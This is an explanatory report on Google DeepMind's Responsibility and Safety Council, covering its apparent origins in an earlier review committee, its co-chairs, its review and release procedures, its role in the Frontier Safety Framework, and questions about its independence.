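# The Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council: its origin, members and authority

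## What is the council, and did it begin with the 2023 merger?

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is an internal review group at Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Its members are senior staff who review research projects, AI models and planned collaborations for ethical and safety problems and advise the teams doing the work. On its web page *Responsibility & Safety*, Google DeepMind calls the council a "longstanding internal review group" and says that it evaluates this work against the AI Principles, the rules for AI that Google first published in 2018. The company lists Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, and Lila Ibrahim, who was chief operating officer until January 2026, as the council's co-chairs.

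Two other bodies have similar names. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper on how the laboratory tests its models, contrasts this focus with the RSC's role of reviewing the laboratory's work on ethical and safety grounds. The Responsible AI Council is made up of senior executives and belongs to Google as a whole.

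Dated statements suggest that the council's origins predate Google DeepMind, which Google created in 2023 by merging two research groups. The name "Responsibility and Safety Council" first appeared in public later that year, a few months after the merger.

### The merger of April 2023

DeepMind started in 2010 and was based in London. It belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was best known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the strongest human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Brain was a team inside Google Research, the company's research division. On its history page, Google DeepMind credits Brain with work including Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text.

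Google announced on 20 April 2023 that DeepMind and its Brain team would become one unit. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI, as it rushed out products to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Colleagues had thought of DeepMind as a place for ideas that might never reach a Google product, and the merger tied it more closely to the rest of the business. Alba and Love also cited a Bloomberg report from the day before, in which Google workers said the company was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up. Those claims raised the question of who would check the new laboratory's output.

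Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, took charge of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Hassabis gave up his post in August 2026, after a little over three years, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, was to become the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

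Neither of the two messages that announced the merger mentions a safety review body, old or new. Both include a general promise to build AI "safely and responsibly". In the public message, *Google DeepMind*, by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai kept Google's research on responsible AI in Google Research, under the executive James Manyika. In his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) created one committee, a Scientific Board led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the progress and direction of research. He also told staff that the unit would have to work with "greater speed" and simplify how it made decisions.

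This omission is only weak evidence, because the messages were short and about reporting lines, and Hassabis would have had no reason to announce a committee that was continuing unchanged. But if the plan for the merged laboratory had included a new safety council, a message that introduced a new board and promised responsible development was the obvious place to mention it.

### A review group before the merger

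Ibrahim's appointment as DeepMind's first chief operating officer became public in April 2018. DeepMind's post welcoming her focused on her record at Intel and the online learning company Coursera, and on her advocacy for social impact, but did not mention a review group.

Four years later, on 24 May 2022, Ibrahim (2022) described a "multidisciplinary leadership group" in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, published eleven months before the merger. The group advised on the potential risks and social impact of DeepMind's research. She wrote that formalising it had been one of her first initiatives after she joined. She had deliberately given it no name or specific objective until its members had met several times, because she wanted them to talk candidly about what responsibility meant to them before they settled into a procedure.

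The word "formalising" suggests that people at DeepMind were already meeting in some looser way when Ibrahim arrived. She also wrote of "evolving" the company's ethical governance rather than starting it. She did not say in the post how much existed before her, or give the name that the group eventually took.

On 14 September 2022, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that an Institutional Review Committee (IRC) met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's "projects, papers, and collaborations". Ibrahim was one of the five authors. The post credits the IRC with endorsing the AlphaFold releases, which began in 2021, so some form of the committee was making decisions about a major release about two years before Google DeepMind existed.

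Ibrahim's leadership group and the IRC were probably the same thing. The two posts came out within four months of each other and describe much the same task, and Ibrahim's name is on both. However, she wrote of a group of leaders, while the September post describes rotating experts from many fields. In November 2022, DeepMind (2022) described another committee, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which was then more than three years old and oversees experiments on human participants to protect them. It is easy to confuse with the IRC because DeepMind modelled it on the "institutional review boards" of universities and hospitals, but it has no visible connection with the later council.

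### From committee to council

The first description after the merger came on 9 June 2023, in an interview with Ibrahim by the technology news site TNW. *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) still describes the body as "an internal review committee" and lists its members as machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. This is probably good evidence that the old committee survived the merger, but it is weakened by doubt about where the description came from. Ibrahim answered by email, the description is in the reporter's words, and it follows the September 2022 post so closely, down to the order of the professions, that the reporter may have taken it from there.

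The new name is on record from 27 October 2023. The British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety and had asked leading developers to set out their safety practices. Six published replies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Google DeepMind wrote in its reply, the *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), that its Responsibility and Safety Council "has been holding regular review meetings for more than five years".

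Five years before that letter was October 2018. The merger came only six months before the letter, so if the claim is right, the council is older than Google DeepMind. Combined with Ibrahim's account, the claim means the regular meetings began in the few months between her arrival in 2018 and the end of that October, unless the company was also counting the looser meetings that may have come before her.

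The company had a reason to stress the council's age: it was answering a government that wanted to know whether its safety procedures were serious, and a long record helps. No public document from 2018 settles how old the council is. The claim is believable because Ibrahim gave much the same account in May 2022, when there was no merger to explain and no summit to prepare for. But she is a senior executive, so both statements come from the company itself.

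Laid side by side, the four descriptions show how much stayed the same and what did not:

| Date | Source | Name of the group | Members | Rules named alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2022 | Ibrahim | None given | A "multidisciplinary leadership group" | None |
| 14 September 2022 | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues | Institutional Review Committee | Rotating experts | DeepMind's Operating Principles |
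| 9 June 2023 | TNW | "An internal review committee" | Experts from the same professions | DeepMind's Operating Principles |
| 27 October 2023 | Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Rotating senior leaders | Google's AI Principles |

The strongest link between the committee and the council is that the company has described both in nearly the same words. In September 2022 it introduced the IRC as a way to help DeepMind's teams "to pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm", and listed the projects, papers and collaborations that the IRC evaluated. Two years later Alexandra Belias, the laboratory's head of product policy, used the same phrase to introduce the RSC in a set of slides, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024). Her list was "research, projects and collaborations", and the company's web page has the same sentence today. The company seems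 to have reused the old sentence with the new name, as one would expect if it thought of the two as one body.

The web page differs from Belias's slides only in including the word "longstanding", so the company may well have added it after September 2024. The word is consistent with the 2018 dating but isn't further evidence for it, since the page has neither a founding date nor an earlier name.

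There are also signs that more than the name changed. The 2022 post placed the committee's work under DeepMind's Operating Principles, which the laboratory had written for itself and described as consistent with Google's. By October 2023 the council's task was to help uphold Google's own AI Principles. The description of its membership referred to senior leaders instead of "rotating experts", although Ibrahim's phrase of May 2022 suggests that leaders may have been members all along. A sceptic could argue that Google DeepMind set up a new council in 2023, gave it the old committee's job, and counted the committee's years as the council's.

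Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced the council's creation, given it a founding date or stated that the IRC became the RSC. It is a well-supported inference that the committee continued as the council, because the company's claim of five years of meetings implies a predecessor and the IRC is the only candidate that fits. The renaming happened between September 2022 and October 2023, and after early June 2023 if TNW's wording reflects the committee's name at the time.

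### Whether Google Brain's work came under the council

If DeepMind's committee continued under a new name, the merger probably gave it much new work, because Brain's researchers and models now belonged to the same laboratory. The company has never said so directly. It came closest in the October 2023 letter, which described the council's membership as "designed to be representative across teams and functions". Such a council would probably include people from Brain, but the letter does not mention Brain's staff or how the company brought them in.

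The models are better evidence. Imagen began at Google Brain, and *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on a later version, says that the RSC reviews a model's performance before launch to make release decisions. The council's remit therefore included at least one line of work from Brain by August 2024. It also includes Gemini, the family of general-purpose models that the merged laboratory builds. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls the RSC "our governance body" and says it gives guidance while a model is still in development.

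There is no public record of when the council first reviewed a Brain project, or of what happened to any reviews under way in April 2023. Before the merger, Brain was part of Google Research, and Google had its own central team that reviewed the ethics of new AI before launch. That team may have reviewed Brain's projects, and may have continued to review some of them after the merger. The October 2023 letter describes both the central team and the RSC, but not how they divided the work.

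## Who chairs the council, and who sits on it?

In its descriptions of the council, Google DeepMind names only the co-chairs, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King. It describes the other members only as "senior leaders" who rotate. The co-chairs' careers and opinions are on record, so they are the best guide to what kind of people do the reviewing.

### Lila Ibrahim

Ibrahim came to DeepMind as a manager with no training in AI. She studied electrical engineering at Purdue University and worked at the chip maker Intel from 1993 to 2010, where she was for a time chief of staff to its head, Craig Barrett. She then joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, and later became chief operating officer and president of Coursera. These details come from Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, a profile on a recruitment site that seems to copy her own account of her career. Royle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind’s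 chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* that she had more than 50 hours of interviews before she got the DeepMind job.

DeepMind appointed Lila Ibrahim as its first Chief Operating Officer to help build "a unique type of organisation". In the post announcing her appointment, *Welcoming Lila Ibrahim our first Chief Operating Officer*, the company argued that it needed this because its machine learning experts worked beside neuroscientists, physicists and ethicists. Formalising the review group was one of the first things she did.

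Lila Ibrahim's biographies differ on which functions she oversaw as chief operating officer. The World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* lists operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and staff and culture. The Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim* lists partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal, communications and government relations. Her job may have changed between the two, or her office may have drafted them loosely. Both put ethics under the same executive as communications and policy. If the Milken list is right, Ibrahim also oversaw the company's partnerships while she co-chaired the body that reviews its planned collaborations. She would have had both the authority to act on a review and an interest in its result.

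Ibrahim has mostly argued for having mixed groups review AI work. She told TNW in June 2023 that an interdisciplinary team was "a crucial component" of building safe and ethical AI. In the same interview, she defended testing hypotheses and submitting results to peer review, arguing that nobody yet has a clear plan for building advanced AI. She also said that feedback from outside experts and communities helps the company refine and retrain its models.

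More recently, Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, asked Ibrahim how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She answered that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. In 2023 she had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. She also told Royle that during the rise of the internet and social media, businesses had talked too little about what could go wrong, and that "we" had failed to discuss risks properly when making investment decisions.

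Ibrahim said two questions keep her awake: whether the company is doing all it can to reduce the risks, and whether it is doing all it can to "maximize the opportunity". A chair with this outlook will probably weigh benefits against harms in a review, and consider the benefits lost if a useful project is held back. This fits TNW's account of the internal review committee, whose members discussed how to extend a technology's benefits as well as which projects needed outside advice.

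### Helen King

King joined DeepMind in its early years and has a much smaller public record. She was senior director of responsibility when Derek Robertson interviewed her for POLITICO in August 2024. In *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King* (Robertson, 2024), he introduced her as one of Google's top decision-makers on AI risk and governance, and she told him she had worked in AI development and research for over a decade. By February 2025 the company called her a vice president.

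King said that to make good decisions, a company should first assemble staff from different fields, then bring in outside specialists who might "introduce a position we might not have thought about". As an example, she said DeepMind had consulted experts in biology, pharmaceuticals, biosecurity and human rights about how to release AlphaFold.

According to TNW, DeepMind sought advice from more than 30 people in that consultation and was considering whether to leave out the predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence. The experts recommended keeping them, and DeepMind did. Users have since learned that these predictions are informative, because low confidence is a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape. This is the company's own success story, but it does show outsiders changing a decision.

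King was more sceptical about evaluations, the tests that developers run to see what a model can do and how it misbehaves. Asked to name an overhyped technology, she chose evaluation tools. She expected them to become crucial but called the attention "somewhat premature", because researchers had not settled how evaluations should work or what makes one good. She had a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Organisations define the term differently, and she wanted them to agree on a definition before legislators wrote detailed requirements.

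King, a co-chair of the council, was in effect admitting that part of the evidence it relies on was immature. Ten months earlier, Google DeepMind had told the British government that the council bases its recommendations on the Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard written analysis of a model's risks, benefits and mitigations, and on the laboratory's suite of evaluations. If the tests cannot settle whether a model is safe, more depends on who reads the results and on their judgement.

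King did not mention the council in the interview, and Ibrahim's remarks to Royle were not about it either. Their statements are evidence of what they believe but provide little evidence of how they run a meeting.

King also probably reported to Ibrahim, directly or through someone else. The Milken biography puts ethics and responsibility under Ibrahim, and Stackforce includes "the Responsibility team" among the groups she led in 2026. If King did report to her, both chairs were in the same line of management, and the second would not have been a check on the first.

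### A panel of experts or a panel of leaders

The two main descriptions of the other members differ. The Institutional Review Committee of 2022 had "rotating experts", while the council of October 2023 was "a rotating set of Google DeepMind senior leaders". The descriptions are easy to confuse because both groups rotate.

Experts get seats on the council for their knowledge. A biosecurity specialist can judge whether a safeguard on a biology model would work, but may have no power to delay the launch or give the project more staff. Senior leaders can often do both, and their colleagues have more reason to listen to them. But a leader may know little about biosecurity, and may run the team whose model is under review or have promised a product that depends on it.

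The council can still draw on specialists who are not members. According to the October 2023 letter, the Responsible Development and Innovation team carries out the Ethics and Safety Assessment with the people building the model, and dedicated research or outside experts support many assessments. Probably specialists write the analysis and leaders decide what to recommend. Many large organisations work this way, but the leaders then depend on what the document contains, and a specialist who would have noticed an omission may not be at the meeting.

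Some people fit both descriptions, so the contrast is limited. A head of security research, for example, is both an expert and a leader.

The 2022 post and the TNW article list members' professions, including ethicists and safety experts, but they describe the older committee and what TNW called "an internal review committee". Google DeepMind's later descriptions of the council, in the letter and on its web page, do not repeat the list. In 2023 the company promised representation across "teams and functions". A function is a department, such as legal or communications, so the council could have a member from every department and still have no ethicist. It may well have several, but the old list is not evidence that it does.

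"Rotating" is also ambiguous. It could mean that leaders serve for a fixed period and are then replaced, which would spread reviewing experience across the laboratory and make it harder for a small group to dominate. It could equally mean that different leaders attend different meetings depending on the project, which would give whoever chooses them considerable influence over the outcome. Under either reading, a chair who stays while the others change will remember more past cases than anyone else, but the company has not explained whether the chairs rotate too.

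### The missing roster

The letter does not name the council's members or say how many there are, how they are appointed or how long they serve. The web page identifies the two chairs but adds nothing else about membership. Neither source shows who took part in any particular review. The names are not necessarily secret, since some members may have mentioned their role in a biography, a talk or the acknowledgements of a paper.

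Without a roster, outsiders cannot check the claim of representation. They cannot tell how many members come from research and how many from product or policy, whether people from the former Google Brain team have seats, or whether members step aside when the council reviews their own team's work.

The company writes that Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council "works closely with the RSC", but this does not establish that Legg sits on both. The two groups could share members or just exchange papers.

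If every member is a Google DeepMind senior leader, as described in 2023, then the council has no outside members. The experts whom King and Ibrahim praise are advisers. They can change a decision, as they did with AlphaFold, but the company has not said that they sit with the council when it makes its recommendation.

### Who chairs the council now

In 2026 Ibrahim changed jobs to become Google DeepMind's first chief AI readiness officer, with the task of helping the world prepare for more powerful AI. Only Stackforce gives the month, January, and it is not a careful source, since it also calls Ibrahim a "CEO". Royle confirms that the promotion came "earlier this year". Team4Tech's *Chief AI Readiness Officer, Google DeepMind*, a biography from the education charity that Ibrahim co-founded, also gives the new title.

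Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page is out of date. A copy from 12 March 2026 describes the council as co-chaired by "our COO Lila Ibrahim" and King, and the wording was the same on 24 November.

| Date | Source | Ibrahim's title | King's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robertson | Not given | Senior director of responsibility |
| 12 March 2026 | Google DeepMind | Chief operating officer | Vice president, responsibility |
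| About April 2026 | Stackforce | Chief AI readiness officer | Not given |
| 12 August 2026 | Royle | Chief AI readiness officer | Not given |
| 24 November 2026 | Google DeepMind | Chief operating officer | Vice president, responsibility |
| 28 November 2026 | Team4Tech | Chief AI readiness officer | Not given |

The November copy is the latest statement that Ibrahim and King chair the council, but it is weak evidence. It gives Ibrahim a title that had been wrong for about ten months, so nobody seems to have checked that sentence recently, and a change of chair could also have gone unrecorded. The March copy has the same fault.

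Other sources from 2026 give mixed evidence. Ibrahim stayed connected to this work after her promotion, since her new remit includes the Responsibility team, according to Stackforce. She was still at the laboratory after August, when Hassabis handed its daily running to Kavukcuoglu and became chair of Google DeepMind, a separate post from chair of the council. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), which announced that change, mentions neither the council nor its co-chairs.

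The biography from late November describes Ibrahim's teams as working with industry, education, government and civil society. It does not mention the Responsibility team, but it is short and may have left the team out. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division in 2026. King's title suggests that she led this team, although the article does not name its head. If she did, and moved with it, she no longer works in the laboratory whose council she is supposed to co-chair, and the 2023 description of the council's members as Google DeepMind leaders no longer fits her.

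The company still names Ibrahim and King as co-chairs, and no source names anyone else, so they probably still hold the role. Neither the company, Ibrahim nor King has confirmed this since the team's move.

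## What does the council review, and can it stop a project?

The council reviews research projects, AI models and planned collaborations, and it can recommend that work on them stop. It is much less clear whether it can order a stop. Most of the company's statements describe it as an adviser. The clearest exception is a February 2025 safety policy that listed the council among the bodies that approve plans for dangerous models. Google DeepMind removed the council's name from that policy later that year.

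### How a model reaches the council

The fullest account of the procedure is the letter that Google DeepMind sent to the British government in October 2023. The Responsible Development and Innovation team first reviews each model that researchers propose to build or update for ethical and safety risks. If the team thinks a model may pose such risks, it writes the Ethics and Safety Assessment with the model's developers and updates the assessment at several stages of development.

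This screening gives the team considerable influence, because a model it considers harmless may never reach the council. The letter does not state whether anyone checks those judgements.

Leading models also go through evaluations. In 2023 the tests already in use for language models covered content safety, fairness and inclusion. The laboratory was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, manipulating people, and "autonomous replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help.

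The council then uses the assessment and test results to recommend whether the developers should continue, and on what conditions. Meanwhile, the developers work on safeguards with other parts of the laboratory.

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the council sees the first assessments of a model's new capabilities early enough to give feedback during development. Before release, it sees the results of "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs on test data withheld from the developers. Withholding the data makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the tests.

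### AlphaFold and SynthID

The best-documented review is the one of AlphaFold by the committee that preceded the council. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing for CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experiments have only recently revealed. Its staff realised that AlphaFold might solve protein structure prediction and began to consider the consequences of releasing it. Many of the risks lay outside their expertise, so they consulted 30 or more outside specialists.

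According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, DeepMind was initially cautious about the danger. The specialists persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Many of them argued for free and wide access. They also recommended that DeepMind keep the low-confidence predictions and advised it on how to present them. Others urged DeepMind to help researchers working on neglected tropical diseases, which attract little funding.

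The committee then "endorsed" a set of releases that followed this advice closely:

- two papers in *Nature*, with open-source code
- a free database of predicted structures, built with the European Bioinformatics Institute
- prominent labels for high-confidence and low-confidence parts of each prediction
- partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases and other underfunded problems.

The review process clearly affected what DeepMind released. The committee's own contribution is less clear, because the ideas in the published account come from the outside specialists. DeepMind has not said whether the committee asked for the consultation or whether it turned down any other plan. AlphaFold was also a fairly easy case, since the specialists mostly wanted more openness. A case where the committee wanted to release less than the developers did would better test its power.

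AlphaFold 3, a later version released in May 2024, went through a similar process. It predicts the structures of a wider range of molecules and how they interact. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes consultations with more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in virology, DNA synthesis and national security. The written assessment estimated the likelihood and severity of each risk and compared the model with resources that scientists already had, such as the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. A "council of senior internal experts" then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback. This was almost certainly the RSC, although Google does not name it. Google also does not describe the feedback or any changes that resulted from it.

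The company credits the council more directly with SynthID, a tool that adds a watermark that software can detect but people cannot perceive to AI-generated content. In the October 2023 letter, Google DeepMind wrote that the council can act as a "catalyst" for new safeguards and gave SynthID as its example. It wrote nothing more on the matter, so the council may have asked for a watermark before it would support a release, or it may have encouraged a team that was already building one.

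By February 2025, Google required any application that generates audiovisual content to include a robust tool like SynthID. If the council did help create SynthID, its influence lasted beyond the review, but Google does not connect the requirement with the council.

Neither AlphaFold nor SynthID was refused. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reviewers regularly suggest research and applications "to change or slow", but gave no example. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any case in which the council or the earlier committee stopped or delayed a project.

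The lack of a public example does not show that the council has never stopped a project. Companies rarely announce products they have dropped, and an early warning might lead researchers to redesign a model before the council had anything to refuse. But outsiders cannot tell how often the council blocks projects, or whether it ever does.

### What the wording implies

The company has described the council's job with several verbs. It used "recommend" in the 2023 letter, which leaves the decision to someone else. To "evaluate" a project means judging it against a standard, but the word doesn't specify what happens if the project falls short.

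Google (2025) used stronger wording, "RSC decisions inform releases", in a filing to the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects reports on how companies manage AI risks. So the council makes decisions of some kind, but if they only inform releases, someone else probably makes the final choice. The Imagen 3 report comes closest to describing the council as having that choice, but it does not specify who makes the release decisions.

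Isaac and Larter (December 2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the council works across teams to monitor emerging risks, review assessments and "implement" safeguards. Implementing a safeguard means changing the model or the rules for using it, so taken literally, this is more than an advisory role. The council's members probably make sure that the teams below them do this work, since a committee of senior leaders is unlikely to build safety filters itself.

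| Date | Source | The council's task | Power implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Google DeepMind | Recommends whether to proceed, and on what conditions | Advice on a specific decision |
| September 2024 | Belias | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations | Judgement, with no stated consequence |
| April 2025 | Google | Makes decisions that inform releases | Strong influence, but probably not the final decision |
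| July 2025 | *Gemini 2.5* | Informs release decisions | Advice on a specific decision |
| December 2025 | Isaac and Larter | Monitors risks, reviews assessments, implements safeguards | Some power to act, but no stated say over release |
| March 2026 | Google DeepMind | Evaluates work and advises teams | Advice |

Belias was already using "evaluates" in September 2024, before the OECD filing used stronger wording, so the table doesn't show the council going from making recommendations to only evaluating. Different people wrote these descriptions for different readers, and they may not have chosen their verbs carefully. Nearly all of the descriptions fit a council that advises on releases but doesn't make the final decision. Its advice could still be hard to ignore, since its members are senior leaders.

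### Who approves a release

The clearest answer is in Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), which describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that reviews model launches and "approves model releases". The report does not identify the forum's members or explain how it reaches a decision. A year earlier, Google wrote that "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI made launch decisions. This may describe the same forum.

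The 2026 report does not mention the RSC. Google writes that it "ultimately deemed" Gemini 3 safe to deploy, but does not say who made that judgement. Only seven months earlier, *Gemini 2.5* had described the council as informing release decisions, so it seems more likely that the council advises and the forum decides than that the forum has taken over the council's work before launches.

The omission is also not good evidence that Google has abolished the council. Isaac and Larter described the council as active two months before the report, and the company's web page still named it a month after. Google also left the council's name out of its 2025 account of AlphaFold 3, then used it in the OECD filing two months later.

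Several other bodies have a part in these decisions. Google's Responsible AI Council assesses new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. Google has not said that this council hears appeals from the RSC. The AGI Futures Council, which is separate from Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council, draws its members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google does not describe it as reviewing individual launches.

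Products go through separate reviews. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how Google's AI Principles team assessed products such as Gemini Advanced, a version of the company's chatbot, before launch. For the version for developers and businesses using Google's cloud services, the product review led to extra safety tests on business data and further safeguards. The report attributes these additions to the product review, not to the council.

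There is no published rule on who can overrule the council. The Launch Review forum presumably can, if it approves releases and the council only advises on them. The heads of Google DeepMind and Google probably can too, as the heads of most companies can overrule internal committees. It is not known what happens when the forum wants to release a model that the council has advised against, or whether anyone must record the reasons for the decision.

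### The Frontier Safety Framework

The council's strongest documented power comes from the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. The policy defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tests are supposed to show when a model is approaching one of these levels, and the company then draws up a response plan.

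Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model set off the warning before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other measures, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from passing a critical level unprotected. No particular body had the job of choosing between these options.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve each response plan, and listed the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. A body that must approve a plan can also reject it, so its power goes beyond giving advice. A response plan could include a pause in deployment or development.

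However, the policy introduced the three councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so the company could send a plan to one of them and bypass the others. The RSC may therefore never have approved a plan. Only the AGI Safety Council had a definite ongoing task, which was to periodically review how the company was carrying out the policy.

For models that reached a critical level for misuse, the February 2025 version also required a "safety case", a written argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The company would not make such a model generally available until the appropriate governance body had judged the safety case adequate, but the policy again did not say which body that was. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) quoted Tom Lue on the new version, identifying him as general counsel and head of governance, so the company's chief lawyer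 also had a senior role in this system.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published in September 2025, no longer names any of the three councils. Instead, an "appropriate governance function" judges the safety case. The update also extends this check to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which now needs approval too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the newest version the company listed in July 2026, keeps the phrase. It also lets the company skip a full capability assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. A new section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but names no council.

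A member of the research organisation GovAI criticised this section for not explaining who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. The criticism appeared in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review of the update.

Google DeepMind may have removed the names to avoid rewriting the policy whenever it reorganised. Or it may have moved the authority to another body, perhaps the Launch Review forum. Either way, the policy is no longer evidence that the RSC can reject a plan for a dangerous model.

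### The 2025 change to the AI Principles

The council judges projects against Google's AI Principles, so its standard changes whenever Google rewrites them. Google rewrote them in February 2025 and dropped its list of applications it would not pursue.

The October 2023 letter reproduces the earlier version. It had seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, followed by four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

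- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

DeepMind's own Operating Principles, which the earlier committee applied, ruled out the same four areas.

The new version's three themes are bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google says its core is a commitment to pursue AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google had previously applied a very similar test only to technologies that carried a material risk of harm, alongside outright bans on weapons, unlawful surveillance and violations of human rights. With those bans gone, weighing benefits against risks has become the main test for every project.

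This makes it harder for a council member to argue for refusing a weapons project. In 2023, a member only had to show that the project was for weapons. Now the member has to persuade colleagues that the project's benefits don't justify its risks, and some colleagues may consider national defence a very large benefit.

Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, gave the company's reasons for the new principles in her foreword to the 2025 progress report. She wrote that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use every day. She added that international bodies such as the G7 group of large economies had produced their own guidance, and that the new principles reflected what Google was learning as AI advanced.

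The point about general-purpose technology is a reason to add a rule about how customers use a model, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop its promise not to build weapons. The old rule on weapons depended on a technology's main purpose, and a model like Gemini does not have one. An army could use it to plan deliveries or to select targets, and Google could argue in both cases that it had not built a weapon.

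A flat prohibition is also easier for outsiders to check. If Google had built a weapon under the old principles, anyone who learned of it could have seen that the company had broken its promise. Outsiders would need to know how Google weighed the benefits and risks to judge whether a military project, such as work under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, meets the new test, but the company does not publish the council's reviews.

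## How independent is the council from the company it reviews?

The council belongs to the company whose work it reviews, so it cannot be independent in the way a regulator is. It can still be more or less free of the people who want a project to go ahead. Four tests help to show how free:

- Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?
- Whom do the reviewers report to?
- How much of the work can they see?
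- Can anyone outside the company check their decisions?

Google DeepMind does not say in its October 2023 letter or on its web page who appoints the council's members. Whoever appoints them, the members presumably depend on the laboratory's management for pay and promotion, and a member who opposes a launch may be opposing their own manager.

The letter and the web page also leave unclear whether the council reports only to the head of the laboratory or can take a dispute to Alphabet's board. The difference matters most when people disagree. The head of the laboratory is responsible for a launch and can overrule the council on it if the council reports only to him. If the council could go to the board, he would have to defend his decision to someone above him.

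The council's independence is strongest in its access to information. The company says the council sees assessments and test results before a release, although another team screens models and decides which ones reach it.

Outsiders can check very little, because the company publishes neither the council's reviews nor a list of its members.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders. The council is advisory, so it is more like Microsoft's committee than Meta's board. The paper also lists DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, the council's probable predecessor, and says it oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy.

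Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee a working board. Schuett counts Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as a failure. Google dissolved that council in 2019, less than two weeks after announcing it, following protests over its membership.

### The 2014 ethics board and the governance talks

DeepMind's founders wanted stronger protection than an internal committee. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Alex Turner, a former member of the laboratory's AI safety team, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google also promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes (Turner, 2026). In 2022, Ibrahim described the origins of her review group but did not trace it to the 2014 board.

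The founders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure. Hassabis first wanted DeepMind to become a stand-alone company under Alphabet, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, later did. According to insiders, Alphabet executives refused because they considered AI too important to the business and because DeepMind's only customer was Google.

DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, among other options, but Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. This board was probably not the Institutional Review Committee, which had rotating experts.

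Without a separate legal structure, Google kept control of appointments. Such a structure could have given people outside Google's management a say in who did the reviewing.

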